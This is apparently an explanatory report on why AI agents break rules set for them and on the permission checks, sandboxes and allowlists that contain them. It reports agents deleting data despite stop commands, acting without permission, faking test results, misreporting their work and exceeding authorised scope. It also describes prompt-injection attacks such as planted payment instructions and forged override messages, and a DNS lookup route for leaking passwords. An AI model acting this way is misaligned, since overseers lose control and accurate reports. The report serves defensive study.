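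Li and colleagues' survey of benchmarks attributes what appears to be the same incident to compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit a rule such as "confirm before acting". This is one of several ways a rule can stop affecting an agent's behavior in a long conversation. If this explanation is right, the rule was no longer in the text the model received, so the agent did not consider the rule and reject it.

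Unfinished-Bench largely excludes that failure for rules that the user states. Its harness also summarises long conversations but always keeps the first message, which contains the user's instruction. The 8.5% rate therefore applies when the rule stays in the context, and an agent whose harness drops such rules could break them more often.

Compaction does not explain why the agent failed to obey the commands to stop, which arrived during the deletion. Those commands were also conventional, because they reached the agent as messages and depended on the model to act on them. Ending the agent's process or revoking its access to the mailbox would have stopped it whatever the model did.

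Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London also produced the count behind press reports of nearly 700 cases. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside deception, misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. This returned 3.39 million posts, which a cheap language model narrowed to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which the study defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. The 895 posts that met the threshold of 5 came to 698 incidents after the researchers merged reports of the same event.

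Most of these are not strong cases. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. A score of 5 means scheming or something related to it explains the incident better than an ordinary error does, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report's credibility is in some doubt. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts, and the model's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than their own scores had agreed with each other.

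The total also covers more than broken rules. Some agents disobeyed a plain instruction, such as a Gemini coding agent that pushed code to a production repository although its system instructions forbade this without the user's permission. Others invented test results or falsely claimed to have saved a file. In another case, Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a whole drive when asked to clear a cache. It seems to have misunderstood the request rather than defied it.

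An incident entered the count only if someone noticed it, posted about it on X with a picture or link, and used words that matched the search. The researchers picked X partly because many people who deploy AI systems for work use it, so these users probably account for much of the sample. Violations that an agent concealed or misreported are probably missing, and the false reports in Unfinished-Bench suggest that there could be many. Dramatic or exaggerated stories, by contrast, are more likely to spread. The 698 incidents cannot be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in those five months.

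The trend is somewhat more informative. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the increase could reflect a greater tendency to misbehave, wider use of agents or better reporting.

The count continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the July total at over 300, nearly double June's, and Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 for the year so far. If the method has stayed the same, July was about level with February and March, and June was well below them, so the steep winter rise did not continue.

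The field reports show that these failures happen outside laboratories, to people who were not trying to provoke them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues judged most of the harm to be limited or easy to reverse, largely because agents still work mainly on code and data that have backups. In one of the exceptions, a coding agent destroyed a production system holding two and a half years of student submissions.

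### What a small rate adds up to

An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks, independently each time, has about a 95% chance of breaking it at least once in 300 tasks (1 − 0.99^300). On average, it would break the rule in three of those tasks.

The 1% in this calculation is a rate over all tasks, so an operator has to multiply a benchmark result by the share of tasks that contain a conflict. Suppose one task in 50 contains a conflict, and the agent behaves like the average model in Unfinished-Bench under pressure. If the user has stated the rule, the overall rate is 0.02 × 8.5%, or 0.17%, and the chance of at least one violation in 300 tasks is about 40%. If the rule appears only in a document, the overall rate is 0.87% and the chance is about 93%. One in 50 is invented for illustration, and the operator would have to estimate the real share from the agent's work.

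Independence is also a strong assumption, because violations tend to cluster in particular models and situations. Suppose ten companies each give an agent 300 tasks, and the agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks at one company and never at the other nine. The average is still 1% of tasks, or three violations per company, but nine companies see none and the tenth sees about 30. Clustering makes a company that knows nothing about its own situation less likely to see any violations, but it makes them much more damaging for the company that has the problem.

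The same arithmetic limits what testing can show. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of tasks, a tester needs about 300 independent tasks without a violation. A company that runs 20,000 tasks a year and wants at most a 5% chance of any violation that year needs a rate below roughly one in 390,000. Showing this by testing alone, with the same 95% confidence, would take more than a million tasks without a violation.

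## Can training or wording make a stated rule hold better?

If tests don't show that an agent breaks a rule rarely enough, its operator can try to reduce violations by rewording the rule, moving it or repeating it in the text the model reads. The developer can also train the model to rank some instructions above others. Both methods can help, but neither makes the rule an enforced restriction.

### Why a rule can lose influence

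A rule in the context competes for influence on each next token with the user's request, the tool results and the model's own earlier answers. Current models combine all this text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the network gives every token *i* in the context a score *s*ᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Every extra token adds a term to the sum, so the rule's weight shrinks unless its own scores rise. If all scores were equal, a rule of 100 tokens would get 3.8% of the weight in a context of 2,639 tokens and 0.8% in one of 12,623. Real scores are far from equal, because the network learns in training to score relevant text highly. A longer context therefore makes it harder to maintain a rule's influence, but how much is lost also depends on the scores.

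Prohibitions may weaken more than requirements as the context grows. If a rule requires every answer to begin with "STATUS:", the context soon contains many answers that do, and models tend to continue such patterns. Answers that obey a ban on bullet points create no comparable pattern, and one answer that breaks the ban gives the model an example to copy.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

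*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell steadily as conversations got longer, across several model architectures. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) used 4,416 trials on 12 models to test whether compliance with prohibitions falls faster.

In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated server fault. At turn 2 it read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. The user then kept asking it to continue, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 requested a long incident report. A program checked that report against the eight rules.

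Gamage ran this script under three conditions. In the plain condition, only the conversation grew. The second added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third added 20 neutral definitions of similar length, to separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of their content.

The clearest decline came from Mistral Large 3 in the plain version, with 30 trials at each depth:

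| Rule | Kept at turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a fixed audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

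The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Two prohibitions weakened badly, one weakened somewhat and two barely changed. Models did not always follow requirements either, since Qwen 3.5 left out the audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Positive wording does not seem to be a remedy, because the bullet-point rule in the policy file already included an instruction to use numbered lists instead.

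Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, but this remains a hypothesis because commercial services don't expose attention weights. The padding test, which gave two models neutral definitions, is evidence against a simple version of it. Extra length explained 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, and the content of the cloud definitions explained the rest. Neither model was among the four with rule-by-rule results, so the cause of Mistral's decline is still unknown.

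The result has several other limits. Gamage did not test whether security rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords, weaken at the same rate as a ban on bullet points. The rules came from a file, although operators usually put such rules in the system prompt. The OpenAI and Anthropic models dated from 2024 and 2025. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, so decay over 25 turns is not inevitable.

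### Repeating the rule

Re-injection means the harness inserts the rule into the context again shortly before the model acts. Gamage recommends doing this at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. In the plain version, compliance with the bullet-point rule dropped below half shortly after those points. With the cloud definitions present, Qwen 3.5 followed that rule in only 10% of reports at turn 5, so a reminder every 7 turns would come too late. Gamage claims that re-injection restores compliance but reports no trial of it. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model exceeded its word limit on turns 2 and 3 and returned to it after a reminder on turn 4.

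*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides a better test. It examines rules that can disappear from the context during compaction, when the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Chen gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, let routine work accumulate, and then had the user request the forbidden action. No model complied while the rule was in the context. After a single summary, the models carried out the forbidden action in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

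Chen then had the harness restore the original rule, word for word, after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in 189 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true violation rate could be as high as about 1.6%. With the reminder, the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions in a separate test, so it did not make them overcautious.

Putting rules in the system message also helps. In Chen's tests, rules in a system message that the harness always preserved did not decay, while the same rules in a user message, a memory entry or a tool result did. An operator who controls the system prompt can therefore avoid this failure without reminders. For rules that lose influence while still in the context, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev, whose harness sends a short reminder just before the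 step where the model tends to go wrong. Its developers saw higher compliance when it sent reminders as user messages rather than system messages, though they give no figures.

When the harness re-injects a rule, it guarantees that the rule is present, but the model can still break it. In one of Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 17% when a planted message was disguised as an operator's update cancelling the rule. Labelling the rule as one that no message in the conversation could override reduced violations only to 10%.

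### Training a model to rank instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, teaches a model whose instructions take priority when two conflict. According to The Decoder, that version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognised three levels of priority and relied on language models as judges. But the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested a model with this protection and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

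OpenAI currently gives system instructions the highest priority, followed by developer, user and tool instructions. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that the developer has told not to give away answers. When a student asks for the solution to an equation, a well-trained model starts the factoring and leaves the last step to the student.

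Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the intended behaviour with sets. Let *B* be the responses that the higher levels still allow, and *C* the responses that satisfy the next level down. If the two sets overlap, the model should choose from the overlap. If they don't, it should ignore the lower instruction and choose from *B*. Their training turns this definition into rewards:

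1. A language model writes a simple high-priority instruction, such as "only answer yes or no", and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys it. The researchers test each checker on sample responses and review it by hand.
2. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-priority message meant to make the trained model break the instruction. It tries its message on the current version of that model, learns whether it worked, and revises it within a fixed number of tries.
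3. The trained model answers the final message several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. An update to the model's weights makes the answers that scored well more likely. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

The instructions are deliberately simple so that a failure shows a wrong priority rather than a lack of ability. A program does the scoring because a model acting as judge can be fooled. The training set also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them gets no credit. When the researchers left these requests out, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

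In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The trained model had to work out how the instructions related before answering, and it was meant to reject only the conflicting part of a request and help with the rest.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues at NVIDIA and Berkeley found that existing training sets lacked cases where two instructions set entirely different tasks (*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, 2026). They built 9,544 such cases. In one, the system message contains an instruction to wrap the user's text in tags, while the user's text contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The researchers rewarded models in training for treating the user's text as material to process. To measure the effect,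 they divided performance with a conflict by performance without one. On tasks unlike those in training, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for one small model and 19.4 for another. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

### What the training achieves

Guo and colleagues measured the share of conflicts in which the response satisfied the higher-priority instruction. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but users' preference scores fell slightly. Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the conflicting message helped the original model. After the training, such additions brought little or no further gain and reduced the model's general performance more.

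The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers broke the original model's instructions on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model's on 11.7%. They averaged about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, and 0.4% of attempts succeeded.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.99% on the company's hierarchy tests, in which users try to override a higher-priority instruction. The agents in Unfinished-Bench mostly faced no such attempt and broke rules to finish a job, which is a different failure. OpenAI built a test closer to Unfinished-Bench after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in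 none.

Differences between models are the best argument that training matters. In Unfinished-Bench, models given the same tasks and harness had very different violation rates, so the cause must lie in the models. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of one training method, because the models also differ in size and many other ways. Guo and colleagues tested a single method by comparing results before and after applying it, and found a real gain.

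How far a good result carries over to other situations is much less certain. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on). In OpenAI's own scope test, GPT-6 Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

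### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

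Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-6 Astra shows the other side of this trade-off, warning developers that the model is more likely to ask questions and may stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

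OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression. Its size is unknown because the press reports give no violation rates. The tests caught it before release, which is a reason to test every new version. But a company that had relied on GPT-6 Astra's restraint could not have assumed that the next version would be as restrained. OpenAI's tests also don't cover the rules that each customer writes.

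### What rate is good enough

The violation rate an operator can accept depends on what a violation costs. Suppose a rule conflicts with an agent's task *N* times a year, the agent breaks it with probability *p* each time, and each violation costs *L*. The expected yearly loss is *NpL*, so an operator willing to lose *B* a year needs *p* ≤ *B*/(*NL*). The table uses *N* = 1,000, *B* = $1,000, and violation costs invented for illustration.

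| Breach | Cost of each | Highest acceptable rate | Independent tests without a violation needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formatting slip | $1 | Any | None |
| A wrong edit that someone notices and reverses | $100 | 1% | About 300 |
| Permanent loss of customer records | $100,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A sentence in the prompt is enough for the formatting rule. For the reversible edit, a well-trained model with the rule in its system prompt could be good enough, and the operator can test this with reasonable effort. However, a mistaken edit does little harm only if somebody notices it, and agents often fail to report their own violations.

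Even the best published compliance rate, 99.99%, is too low for the customer records. If it carried over to this work, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year, ten times the limit. Rules that people are trying to break need an even stricter standard, because attackers can retry until something works. For those rules, *N* has to be the number of attempts rather than the number of tasks.

If losing its records even once would ruin a company, it also shouldn't rely on an average. It should remove the agent's permission to delete them, whatever rate it has measured in tests.

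## How are tools, files and networks closed to an agent, and how much does that gain?

An operator can take away an agent's power to delete records by hiding the deletion tool from the model, refusing certain calls, issuing a credential that the database won't accept for deletions, or running the agent where it can't reach the database. These measures act at different points on the path from the model to the data, and each depends on different things being set up correctly.

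Excess permissions matter because agents use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although one with fewer privileges would have sufficed. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things an operator can limit: the tools the model sees, whether the current step may use a tool, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and the authority passed to a helper agent.

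### Leaving a tool off the list

The harness normally sends the model a list of tools with each request, including their names, descriptions and parameters. Tool-list filtering removes the tools the agent shouldn't use. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a proxy that does this for MCP servers. The agent presents a signed token that states its role, such as analytics. The proxy looks up which categories of tool that role may use and returns only the tools in those categories.

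A model can still produce the name of a tool that isn't on its list, by guessing or because a planted instruction contains it. The proxy therefore checks the role again when a call arrives and refuses any call outside the permitted categories. This second check enforces the restriction. Filtering the list mainly stops the model from trying forbidden tools, which avoids failed calls and saves context. Uppala estimates that writing out permissions for a registry of 500 tools in the prompt would take about 25,000 tokens per request. The proxy added a median of 1.5 milliseconds of processing on a single test machine.

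The mechanism relies on the token being genuine and every tool carrying the right category. The agent must also have no other route to the same service, such as a command line or a second agent with broader permissions.

The main limitation of filtering an agent's tool list is that each tool is either available or not. An agent that pays suppliers needs the payment tool, and filtering cannot restrict whom the agent pays.

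### Checking each call against a policy

A call policy restricts the arguments as well as the tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checker that sits between the agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids a call, and gives conditions on the arguments. The following policy, in a lightly simplified version of their notation, permits payments of under $500 to two suppliers' accounts:

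```
allow send_payment when {
  recipient in ["ACC-1041", "ACC-2207"],
  0 < amount,
  amount < 500
}
```

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the model generates a call to `send_payment` with recipient ACC-1041 and amount 320.

1. Progent selects the rules that name `send_payment`. There is only one. If there were several, it would try the forbidding rules first.
2. It puts the actual arguments into the conditions. ACC-1041 is on the list, and 320 lies between 0 and 500, so all three conditions hold.
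3. It passes the call to the payment service unchanged.

Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to pay ACC-9313, and the model generates a call for the same amount to that account. The first condition fails, so the rule does not apply. No other rule allows the call, so Progent refuses it by default. It returns an error message with the reason, and the agent can carry on with the rest of the job. Progent would also refuse a payment of $3,200 to ACC-1041, because it fails the third condition. The wording of the planted instruction makes no difference, because the check does not use a language model.

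The policy still allows a good deal of harm. An attacker could make the agent pay ACC-1041 when the money was due to ACC-2207. Ten payments of $499 would also pass, because the check applies to each call separately. The rule also has to specify an account number rather than a supplier's name. Otherwise, someone who could change the account linked to that name could redirect the money.

Every call has to pass through the checker. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent's code, but it then misses calls to built-in tools that bypass the proxy. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

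### Who writes the policy

Because few people would write a new policy for every request, Progent has a language model draft one from the user's task and propose changes as the agent gets more information. For example, the agent may have to open an email to find out what job it describes and which tools that job requires. The email may also contain an attacker's instructions, which could lead the drafting model to propose a harmful rule.

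Shi and colleagues handle this with a program called a solver, which can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If the drafting model lowered the payment limit to $300, the solver would find no such call and the change would take effect. If it raised the limit to $1,000, the solver would find one, such as a $700 payment, and the change would need approval. In the researchers' tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

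On AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Progent also did better than a method in which a language model picks the permitted tools before the task starts. Like any tool list, that method can only allow or remove a whole tool, so it cannot block an attack that uses a tool the task needs without also blocking the task.

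These main tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The rule that permissions cannot grow without approval therefore blocked none of them, and the results mostly reflect how well the language model wrote the policies. When the researchers kept the first policy fixed, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. The attacks that succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

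An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), criticises Progent for covering only tool calls and for relying on a language model to recognise malicious text when it updates policies. The first criticism is correct, because an attack that changes what the agent tells the user never reaches the checker. The second applies to a version without the solver. With the solver, a fooled model can still propose a bad expansion of the policy, but the expansion takes effect only if whoever approves expansions accepts it.

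### Permissions on resources

A rule about the `send_payment` tool doesn't stop an agent from making the same payment by clicking through the bank's website. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead of the tool. A permission pairs an action with a place in a hierarchy of resources, for example reading the calendar for June 2026. Each application supplies a function that determines which permissions a call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those required, and allows the call only if nothing remains.

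In one AC4A case study, a user let an agent read their calendar for June 2026. The agent could look up free dates in June, but AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. When an agent used Outlook's web page under the same permission, AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw them.

AC4A depends on this translation being correct. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads January when it also reads into February, AC4A cannot detect the error. On web pages, a configuration file maps parts of the page to resources. Any part the file doesn't mention stays visible instead of being denied by default, so a redesign could expose something the file used to cover. Sharma and Grossman consider the upkeep of these mappings the most significant practical limitation. They present case studies but no attack rates, so AC4A's benefit is harder to judge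 than Progent's.

AC4A also handles the payment policy less well. Its permissions can't yet compare amounts, so an application would have to define "checkout" and "checkout under $200" as separate resources.

### Limits that depend on earlier calls

A checker needs a record of what the agent has already done to stop ten payments of $499. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds quotas to permissions. A quota of two on the payment rule would keep the total below $1,000. Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. This prevents the agent from paying twice when a payment times out but still goes through, but it can also use up the quota on a payment that never happened.

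In the main example, an agent is allowed to send Alice a summary of a private report once. Agenra looks up Alice's address in a designated directory, stores it, and records which operation produced each piece of text.

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the public summary to Alice's address | Allowed |
| Send the full report to Alice | Refused, because the report is confidential |
| Send the summary again, even after a failed attempt | Refused, because the quota is used up |
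| Send Alice public text from another source | Refused, because the approved summarising step did not produce it |

Quotas make policies harder to change safely. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the checker tries the permissions in that order. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover B, so the agent can no longer delete A and then B. It can also delete A twice, which the old policy prevented. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote software that checks whether a revision preserves every permitted job. In tests, it certified all 21 revisions that did and none of the 30 that did not.

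In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply rules to sequences of calls across several agents, using labels on each agent, tool and database. No attack in their benchmarks succeeded. The result assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier, and wrong labels would weaken it. Such rules are similar to information-flow control, which restricts where data may go after an agent reads it.

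### Credentials that the model never holds

The remote service makes the last check, using the credential sent with the request. A read-only credential therefore prevents writing even if every earlier check has failed. This protection covers calls made by scripts, which a checker in the harness may not detect.

Coding agents often start with far more access than this. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI Red Team, notes that such agents run commands with the user's permissions and that the programs they start often inherit every key and password in the user's environment. The team recommends starting with no credentials and adding only those the current task requires. Ideally, a credential broker, a separate program outside the agent's reach, issues a short-lived token when the task needs one.

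A narrow scope limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token, and an early expiry limits for how long. If the program that forwards the agent's requests also attaches the token, the model and its scripts never receive it, so the agent can't leak the token, though it can still misuse it during the task.

An agent's task usually arrives as text, which makes it possible to calculate permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset a human employee's access for every task. It points out that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that nobody issued. But the agent may find another credential in a file, and it can still misuse the ones it receives.

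*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor outside the model that checked whether each instruction record carried a valid signature and whether each deletion fell within the folder named in a token. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. All 83 attempts by agents to delete files outside the permitted folder failed. In 34 of these attempts, the path looked permitted but passed through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another location, so a check that only read the path would have allowed them.

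In a separate test, however, a component with a valid token got the agent to delete files inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. The token showed that the deletion was in scope, but not that anyone wanted it. Leong describes the trials as testing whether the checks work as written, not how well they resist adaptive attackers, and has not released the code or data.

### Sandboxes for files and processes

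Deny rules and the other checks in the harness don't cover what a script does once it has started. According to NVIDIA's team, attackers commonly use an approved tool to run a restricted one.

An operating-system sandbox works at a lower level. A program can open a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks each request from a sandboxed program against the sandbox's rules and grants or refuses it. The same rules apply to any programs that the sandboxed program starts. The check is the same whether the request comes from the agent's file tool, a Python script or a program the agent downloaded. This brings file access on one machine close to complete mediation.

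NVIDIA's team considers two file rules mandatory. The first blocks writing outside the project's folder. One reason is that some files run automatically, such as `.zshrc`, which on many Macs runs whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that could edit it could get a command to run later, outside the sandbox. The second rule blocks changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project folder. These files can define hooks and commands for starting MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. The team wants the user to make such changes by hand, with no option to approve the agent making them.

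The team also recommends blocking the agent from reading most files outside the project, because they may contain keys and private code. It advises operators to destroy and rebuild sandboxes regularly, since old ones accumulate credentials and code from earlier jobs.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, and many products confine the agent's shell commands but leave its file editor, hooks or local MCP servers outside. Common sandboxes, including Docker containers and Apple's Seatbelt, also share the kernel with the rest of the machine, so an exploitable kernel flaw could give a program inside the sandbox control of the whole computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds a barrier for an attacker to break and usually reduces speed only modestly. AI systems have escaped from sandboxes, often because of how people configured the sandboxes.

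### Network allowlists

A network allowlist limits where a sandboxed agent can send data and where it can fetch instructions or software. The sandbox blocks all connections except those to a proxy outside it, and the proxy connects a program to a website only if the site's name is on the list. NVIDIA's team also considers this control mandatory, because it prevents an agent that has read a password from sending it to an arbitrary server.

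Name lookups can provide a way around the proxy. Before connecting to a site, a computer normally gets the site's numerical address from a name server. An agent that looks up "hunter2.attacker.example" sends the password "hunter2" to whoever runs the name server for attacker.example, even if it never connects to the site. NVIDIA's team therefore advises limiting lookups to trusted servers. This only helps if those servers block names that aren't on an approved list, because a server that forwards every lookup also forwards the password.

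The allowlist doesn't prevent an agent from sending data to an unsafe destination on a listed site. A code-hosting service may be essential for a programming task, but anyone can open an account there, including an attacker who wants to receive stolen files. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy can usually read the site's name but not the contents of the request. A credential that can write only to the user's own repository limits what the agent can do on such a site.

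Several parties are responsible for setting up these layers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to tie permissions to the current task and build checks that run before each tool call. It asks organisations that deploy agents to prevent the agents from having excessive access to the host machine, and it asks cloud platforms to supply isolated environments with restricted files and networks. Gaps can remain if each party assumes that another has closed them.

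### Forbidden tools compared with missing tools

Uppala compared an instruction not to use certain tools with a proxy that withheld them. The test had 200 tasks, each designed to tempt an agent with one role into using a tool that belonged to another. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools. The table shows how often it chose a forbidden one:

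| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the first column's condition, nobody had told the model which tools were off limits, so those rates don't measure disobedience. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes rates of 48% to 68% to models that had explicit instructions. The zeros are not really measurements either, because any model would score zero if it had to choose from a list that left out the off-limits tools.

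The middle column is the informative one, but the test's design probably inflates its rates. The settings forced the model to choose a tool every time, so it could not decline or ask a question. All three models were also small. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a leading model that could refuse would use a forbidden tool, but they do show that the same written list can affect models very differently.

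Uppala then let the models decide whether to call a tool. This second test had 140 ordinary requests that the agent's permitted tools could fulfil and 100 that they could not.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed: no guidance | List in prompt | Tools withheld | Impossible requests with no tool call: list in prompt | Tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
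| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

With only the written list, Haiku called no tool on 99% of the impossible requests. These requests differed from those in the first test, but the result suggests that much of Haiku's 11.5% came from being forced to choose. Llama, by contrast, called a tool for most of the impossible requests even when the proxy had withheld the forbidden tools. It could not exceed its permissions, but it used permitted tools for jobs they didn't fit.

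On ordinary work, Llama completed more tasks with the shorter list and Qwen completed fewer, although the proxy never refused a permitted call. Haiku completed so few tasks in any condition that its results are weak evidence about the proxy.

### What each layer added in one benchmark

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) examines several layers of a system in turn. The system follows separation of duties, an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. One component drafts an action, a second decides whether to allow it, a third carries it out, and a fourth audits the records. Each approval works only once and only for the exact file that the second component examined, so an agent cannot get one script approved and then run another.

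The benchmark contains 313 cases on a Windows machine. The main measure uses 117 commands that try to do something forbidden in a disguised form, for example by writing a protected folder's name in an abbreviated style or by deleting a file through Python instead of the usual command. Jing counted how many of them each version of the system let through, and how many of 54 ordinary tasks it refused:

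| Version | Disguised attacks let through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| A gate that inspects the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All four components with bound approvals | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The text gate stopped more than half of the attacks, but one file can have many names, and the gate's rules didn't cover them all. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the gate missed. Alternative file names are less of a problem for the sandbox because it acts on the file that the operating system is about to open, whatever name the command used.

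Most of these figures come from the checks' decisions rather than from attacks that ran. For the first three versions, an attack counted as successful if the checks permitted it. For the last version, Jing used a set of rules to predict what the sandbox would refuse, so the 7.7% is a predicted rate.

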